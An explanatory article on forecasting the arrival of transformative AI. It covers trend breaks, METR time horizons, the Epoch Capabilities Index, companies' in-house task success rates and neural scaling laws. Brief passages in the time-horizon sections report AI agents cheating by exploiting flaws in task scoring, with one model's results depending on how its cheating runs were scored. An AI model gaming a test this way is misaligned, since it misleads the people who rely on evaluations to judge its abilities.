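# Forecasting when transformative AI capabilities arrive from a few changes in trend, and judging such forecasts

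## What it means to forecast the date of a capability

A forecast of when an AI capability will arrive gives probabilities for the date when an AI system will first be able to do a specified thing. The capability may be modest, such as finishing a day's programming work without help, but much of the interest is in a far larger one, which forecasters call transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also offers more concrete tests, one of which is whether AI could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

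Forecasters estimate the date by surveying researchers, running prediction markets or projecting the growth of computing power. Some track measurements of AI performance over time, looking for the point when one general method starts to improve steadily across many tasks, or when progress changes speed. These changes are attractive as signals because they may come years before the capability itself, but forecasters have observed only a handful of them.

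### Possibility, method and date

Someone who says "AI will do most office work by 2035" is claiming that a machine could do such work, that some method (usually the one developers use now) will produce that machine, and that this will happen before 2036. People often argue for one of these claims with evidence that is about another.

Many people have correctly predicted a technology but misjudged when it would arrive. For *Timing Technology*, Gwern reread a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab and found its picture of a future with broadband and pocket computers remarkably accurate. Most of the people in it had missed the timing by a few years, and others made the fortunes. Videophones appeared at the 1964 New York World's Fair, failed, and became a stock example of a product nobody wanted, but in 2012 Gwern watched an aunt make a video call on an iPhone. Virtual reality took more than half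 a century, and the last part of the delay was apparently not technical. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset maker Oculus, thought someone could have built his device in 2007 for a few thousand dollars if anyone had been paying attention. Gwern's cases are technologies that eventually arrived, so they show how large timing errors can be but are little evidence of how often visionaries are right about what is possible.

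In a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work), according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the accompanying panel's reasons, including poor long-term planning and the inability to learn continuously. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so its judgement predates more than a year of new models. That judgement also does not imply a date for AGI, because a researcher who thinks an ingredient is missing may expect someone to find it next year or in thirty years.

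The two claims can be combined into one probability. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the present method is enough, a 50% chance of arrival by 2035 if it is, and a 5% chance if it is not. The overall probability of arrival by 2035 is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. A forecaster who extends the trend of the present method and reports 50% has assumed, without saying so, that the method is enough.

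A forecast date also depends on how the capability is defined. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The pooled answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, the 50% date was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note this 69-year gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked. They add that a question's framing can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed.

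### Benchmarks, frontier models and trends

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. In a plot of progress, the frontier is usually the best score so far, so a new model that scores below the record adds no point to it.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023. The GPT-4 figure is about 11,000 times larger, but it is a rough reconstruction from public information. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute from 2010 to 2024 at five to six months.

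Both models are transformers, a general architecture that developers train in much the same way for many different tasks. Reasoning models build on the same architecture, but their developers add a stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), after which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

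Here, a trend is the rate at which the frontier score rises, and a trend break is a lasting change in the slope or level of the series. The acceleration factor is the slope after the break divided by the slope before it. Epoch AI places one such break around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. A leap in one skill is different from a trend break. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models abruptly became better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, while overall performance improved steadily.

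### A single date and a timeline

Forecasters use the word timeline for a probability distribution over dates, which gives the probability that the capability will have arrived by each year. The median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The mode is the most probable year, and it often falls earlier than the median because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median for an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability once AI takes over AI research) to 2028 while the project was under way. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the story stayed centred on 2027 both because changing it would have been annoying and because 2027 was still his modal year.

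A median alone doesn't show how spread out a forecast is. The researchers who gave even odds for 2047 also gave a 10% chance for 2027, and anyone preparing for early arrival needs the 2027 figure more than the median. In 2016, Karnofsky gave no median. He said he had seen nothing that justified confidence about timing, and committed only to a probability of at least 10% within twenty years.

The meaning of a forecast's median date also depends on whether the forecast allows for the event never happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on forecasting questions. Its demanding standard for AGI was a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for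 no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts put 25% on it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The results are rough because they combine group medians from separate questions, but they show that "a median of 2050" here means a probability nearer 40% than 50% by that year. The overall probability reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

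### Two lines through four points

An invented example shows why a trend break is hard to turn into a date. Suppose a general index of AI ability has been rising by 6 points a year and stands at 100 when something changes. Over the next twelve months, four models set new records. Forecasters agree that a score of 190 would mark the capability they care about. One thinks the index now rises by 12 points a year, an acceleration factor of 2, and another thinks it rises by 18, a factor of 3.

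| Months after the break | Observed score | Line at 12 points a year | Line at 18 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 105 | 103 | 104.5 |
| 6 | 106 | 106 | 109 |
| 9 | 113 | 109 | 113.5 |
| 12 | 114 | 112 | 118 |
| Average miss | | 2 points | 2 points |
| Time from break to 190 | | 7½ years | 5 years |

Both lines miss the observed scores by 2 points on average. The sums of their squared misses, a more common measure of fit, are 24 and 25.5, which are too close to choose between the lines with only four data points. Yet the lines reach 190 two and a half years apart. The old trend of 6 points a year fits much worse, missing by 5.75 points on average, and would not reach 190 for fifteen years. So the forecasters can be fairly sure that progress sped up but still have little idea by how much.

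Waiting a second year helps, because the two lines are then at 124 and 136, far enough apart to distinguish despite errors of 2 or 3 points. But if the faster line is right, two of the five years have already passed. Real forecasting is also harder than this example, in which the forecasters know exactly when the trend broke, the trend is a straight line before and after the break, and everyone agrees on what 190 means.

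### Few breaks and no past cases

Very few earlier breaks are available to help settle such cases, partly because long series of comparable scores are new. When a benchmark saturates, meaning that models reach the top of its scale, testers write a harder one whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of an observer in 2013 who could have projected speech recognition scores to 2015, but could not have used them to predict the take-off in reading comprehension after 2016. Researchers have since built scales that span many tests, such as the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate) and the Epoch Capabilities Index (one score per model, estimated from many benchmarks). These series are still short. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024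 break drew on four years of data and 149 models, only 17 of which set a new record. Because a break is by definition lasting, forecasters need a run of records on both sides of it to recognise one.

Transformative AI has no past cases. Karnofsky counts two transitions of the required size in about 10,000 years, neither involving AI. Two cases show that such transitions happen, but they are far too few to estimate how long after a given change in trend one will follow. Nobody can check forecasters' own record on the question either. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to test calibration, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

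Forecasters therefore predict nearer, measurable events as proxies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is closer to what people care about than success on eight-hour tasks, but it is harder to observe from outside the company.

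Forecasters disagree mostly about the gap between a stand-in, such as a benchmark score, and the capability it represents. The experts who expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030 put AGI two decades later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People can therefore forecast benchmark scores well and still disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, because higher scores may or may not lead to wide effects on society.

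### From measurement to revision

This kind of forecast has six steps: measure, detect, extrapolate, bet, score and revise. In the invented example, forecasters measure ability by placing every model on one index. They detect a break when the old slope of 6 points a year no longer fits, and they extrapolate by extending the new lines to 190. Errors in each step carry over to the next. If the index rewards skills that developers happened to train for that year, the break may be an artefact of the tests, and careful extrapolation won't correct it.

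To bet is to assign a probability to an event, with a written rule for deciding whether it has happened. A forecaster who gives the two lines equal weight, and ignores all others, should put 50% on the index reaching 190 within six years, because only the faster line gets there in time. The same forecaster can also bet on whether the score will exceed 130 at the end of the second year. This is a much weaker test of the larger claim, but it can be settled in twelve months. Scoring compares the stated probabilities with what happened, and must also handle forecasts whose deadlines have not passed.

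Forecasters then use the result to revise the timeline. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* records that the median answer for the first "general AI system" on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. In December 2025, by contrast, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the new model assumed less speed-up of AI research before that point. Its August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes another update from November 2026, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A change in the model can move a forecast by several years, as can news about AI, and a reader who sees only the new date cannot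 tell which was responsible.

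## How AI capability is put on a scale that can be extrapolated

To measure progress over many years, forecasters need a scale that covers both old and new models, but no single benchmark provides one for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, is too easy for the reasoning models o1 and o3, which would probably both score close to 100%.

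Scores between these extremes can also mislead. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while almost every question is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest questions remain. Models that improve at a constant rate will therefore seem to speed up in the middle of the score range and stall near the top.

The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both avoid this problem. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, ranks tasks by how long they take a person. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks from models' scores on them.

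### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The shortest tasks in the original set were 66 small steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems on which an expert can make progress in eight hours, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

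METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by very slow attempts than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. METR then runs each AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools) six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

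Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's successes and failures. In the notation of METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 50% horizon is therefore h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

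Suppose two invented agents both have a 50% horizon of two hours, but success falls more gradually with length for the second.

| Task length for a person | Agent with β = 1 | Agent with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |

The 80% horizon is 30 minutes for the first agent and 7.5 minutes for the second. The second agent is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to complete long ones, so which agent is ahead depends on the success rate the forecaster chooses.

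A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

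METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its results (first groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts), fits a new curve to each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the horizons. These ranges are wide because few tasks are long enough to test the best models. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the decisive range of the original set, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. A developer might gain them by training on similar machine learning and cybersecurity problems.

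### New tasks, a correction and a ceiling

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks narrowed the intervals around the time horizon estimates. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, whereas the upper end under the old set had been 1,268 minutes.

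The new tasks also changed the estimates for older models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Progress since 2023 therefore looked about 20% faster, even though the old and new trends covered mostly the same models. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. A time horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, and a forecaster who combines estimates from two sets can mistake a change in the tasks for a change in AI.

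In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method included a type of penalty that flattens the fitted curve. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A larger problem was that METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from roughly 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs tasks a model cannot do to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for the longest tasks are most often guesses. The top of the interval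 is more than twelve times the bottom, which amounts to over a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the expanded task set nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for that model was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and considered none of them robust.

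On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The longer tasks address the ceiling directly, but measuring how long humans take becomes slower and more expensive as tasks get longer.

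### Tying benchmarks together

The ECI needs no human times. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope α describes how spread out the benchmark's questions are in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, α is high, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

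A hypothetical example with three models and two benchmarks shows how overlapping results put models on one scale. Benchmark A is the reference, so its difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1.

| | Score on A | Score on B | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model Z | not tested | 88% | 3 |

X scored 73% on A, which is σ(1), and Y scored 88%, which is σ(2), so X has a capability of 1 and Y has a capability of 2. Y scored 50% on B, so B has a difficulty of 2. X's capability is one unit below that difficulty, so its score of 12% on B means that B has a slope of 2. Given B's difficulty and slope, Z's score of 88% on B means that Z has a capability of 3. Z never took A, but the formula predicts that it would have scored 95%.

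Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They searched for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A chain of shared benchmarks can thus connect a 2025 model to a much older one even if no single benchmark has scores for both.

The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 5 to every C and every D changes no predicted score. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also changes nothing. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If they had multiplied every value by 20 and added 100, the figures would be 132 and 153. (The published ECI uses a rescaling of this sort.) Saying that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4 would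 therefore be meaningless. Gaps can still be compared. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is slightly more than halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on either scale. An acceleration factor is a ratio, so changing the unit does not affect it either.

A single number leaves out differences between kinds of ability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

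The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 180 minutes, between METR's old and new estimates. The agreement makes it unlikely that either series is just an artifact of its method. But both rely mostly on self-contained tasks with checkable answers, so both could still be misleading about ordinary work.

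### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a May 2025 post, Marcus praised METR's tasks but objected to ranking them by human time. One task, which involves matching payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Marcus thinks it is wrong to assume that such a figure measures how hard the task is for an AI. A person may spend hours on something that a model does easily, and models have failed at tasks as simple as counting the letters in a word.

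In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He used results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and let the data determine the shape of the curve. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

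This supports part of Marcus's objection and matters when looking for a trend break. In Lee's summary of the METR chart, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise falls in the flat stretch, so it may reflect a smaller gain in ability than the chart suggests. Human time still works as a rough ranking over the whole range, from seconds to many hours.

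Capability has no natural unit, so a steady rise in a score need not mean a steady rise in ability. Task length is measured in minutes, but each doubling may not be an equal step in ability. The ECI's steps are equal only if scores follow the assumed curve. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and bend a trend that now looks straight.

METR has also tried measuring AI capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. A measure in dollars has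 a clear practical meaning, but these results depend heavily on one contest and on an uncertain estimate of what human work costs.

### Who sets the times, and which tasks count

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), estimated how much errors in the times could matter. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than they should be by about as much as individuals differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope.

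That answer is good for forecasters who need only the slope, but less so for those who need to know when a model will reach a particular horizon. Even the slope could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the error would then vary with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

Witkin also complains that the tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of differences from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for judgement. Agents do not have to deal with other agents, they rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks penalise a mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues can disagree about whether someone did it well.

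METR accepts much of this. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons on mathematics are similar to those on software, but horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than with an automatic test. In defence of its method, METR argues that the trend is similar in other domains even though the levels differ. This supports using the horizon to track the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day's work in any job.

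The November update begins to test judgement directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tasks and was not surprised by the results. Two tasks are too few to form a trend, but they cover work that researchers would have to hand over to AI before it could run its own research.

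### Benchmark tasks and in-house tasks

AI companies recently began publishing how often agents succeed at their own researchers' work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam used these figures to argue that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, and says the uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

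OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. We can use these for a rough check by treating each range as a single task of its middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
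| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, because the calculation extends a curve far below the shortest tasks in the data and makes none of his adjustments. The result still suggests that his figure is about the right size. He read his figure for Google off a similar chart, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model and which covers only one period.

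Such a large gap could have several causes even if the benchmark is right. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project may be far quicker. Naam cites estimates that this difference could be up to tenfold, which would reduce his gap from 33-fold to about 3-fold. His comparison also depends on an extrapolation, since the highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is only 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

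The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of the tasks given to the earlier invented agent, with its two-hour horizon and β = 1, are impossible because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. Its 50% horizon falls from 120 to 84 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to 7.5. Naam is right to correct for this, but any error in the correction can change his answer a great deal.

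Horizons also depend on the mix of work, so two companies with equally good agents could report quite different horizons if their researchers delegate different tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

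Even so, the gap remains at the lower threshold. The implied 50% horizon inside OpenAI in October was a little over two hours, while METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more in the spring. Real research tasks are clearly harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same nominal length.

Naam also argues that real ability is growing much more slowly than the charts predict. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter between March and October, which supports him. But the 50% horizon rose about 2.6-fold over the same seven months, close to the pace of METR's recent trend. Neither figure is reliable, because both are based on only two ranges of task length. Still, a forecaster could use the same OpenAI data to argue for either rapid growth or near-stagnation by choosing a different success rate.

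## Scaling laws as an early sign that one architecture improves across tasks

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or training compute. Developers can use it before they train a model, whereas the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index describe models that already exist. The error is usually the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

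Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found that loss falls very predictably as models grow. Some observers took this as a sign that the transformer would keep improving at almost everything. They were largely right, but the inference from lower loss to better performance on tasks had much weaker support than the scaling laws did.

### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a power law for each resource that might limit a transformer:

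- L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model)
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

In a power law, multiplying the input by ten always multiplies the output by the same factor. For compute that factor is 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16%, and ten times the data by 20%, provided nothing else is in short supply.

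These formulas can't hold forever, because they approach a loss of zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so we can calculate how much each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss when a developer splits the increase evenly between model size and data.

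| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.17 | 0.36 |
| 5.9 × 10²² | 22 billion | 440 billion | 2.05 | 0.24 |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.92 | 0.10 |

Each step removes about a third of the loss above the floor. But the last step lowers the total loss by less than 3% and raises the typical probability of the right token only from 13.9% to 14.6%. These figures don't show what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't. Kaplan and colleagues thought the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful number, and that a small decrease in it could go with a large improvement in quality.

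### How the law changed between 2017 and 2022

Researchers have fitted power laws to neural networks since at least 1994, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) showed how widely these laws apply. The team, at Baidu, trained leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing shares of the available data, using about 50 years of processor time in total. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, much shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that most theory predicted. Better architectures lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as data grew.

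This was evidence about deep learning in general. The translation model, for example, used LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The evidence about transformers came from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found trends that held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's proportions hardly affected the loss. The loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with the loss on the kind of web text the models had trained on. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, where a model can use more context.

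Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use extra compute mostly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They traced the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training updates shrink over time. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than necessary. They had also studied mostly smaller models.

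Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher's score.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla paper's figures also contained a mistake, because the software for one of its three fits had stopped too early. That fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, whereas the paper had fewer than 500. The general shape of the law has survived both corrections, but a forecaster who relied on the published numbers would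 have been wrong about which models to expect.

Developers no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the actual ratio at 1.7 for GPT-3 and about 1,875 for Meta's smallest Llama 3 model. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a small model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run.

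### Compute spent after pre-training

The laws above cover pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for letting models work longer on each answer. Caballero and colleagues fitted smooth curves to results from both, including those of the game-playing algorithm AlphaZero on Connect Four. But they measured success by the score in one game or environment, so the curves do not establish a general law like the one for loss.

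Using more compute at answering time can improve a model's performance without changing its pre-training loss. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes solves the problem and there is a way to pick out the right answer. If reasoning models caused the trend break that Epoch AI places around April 2024, nobody could have foreseen it from a chart of pre-training loss.

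### The dispute over emergent abilities

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent examples. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

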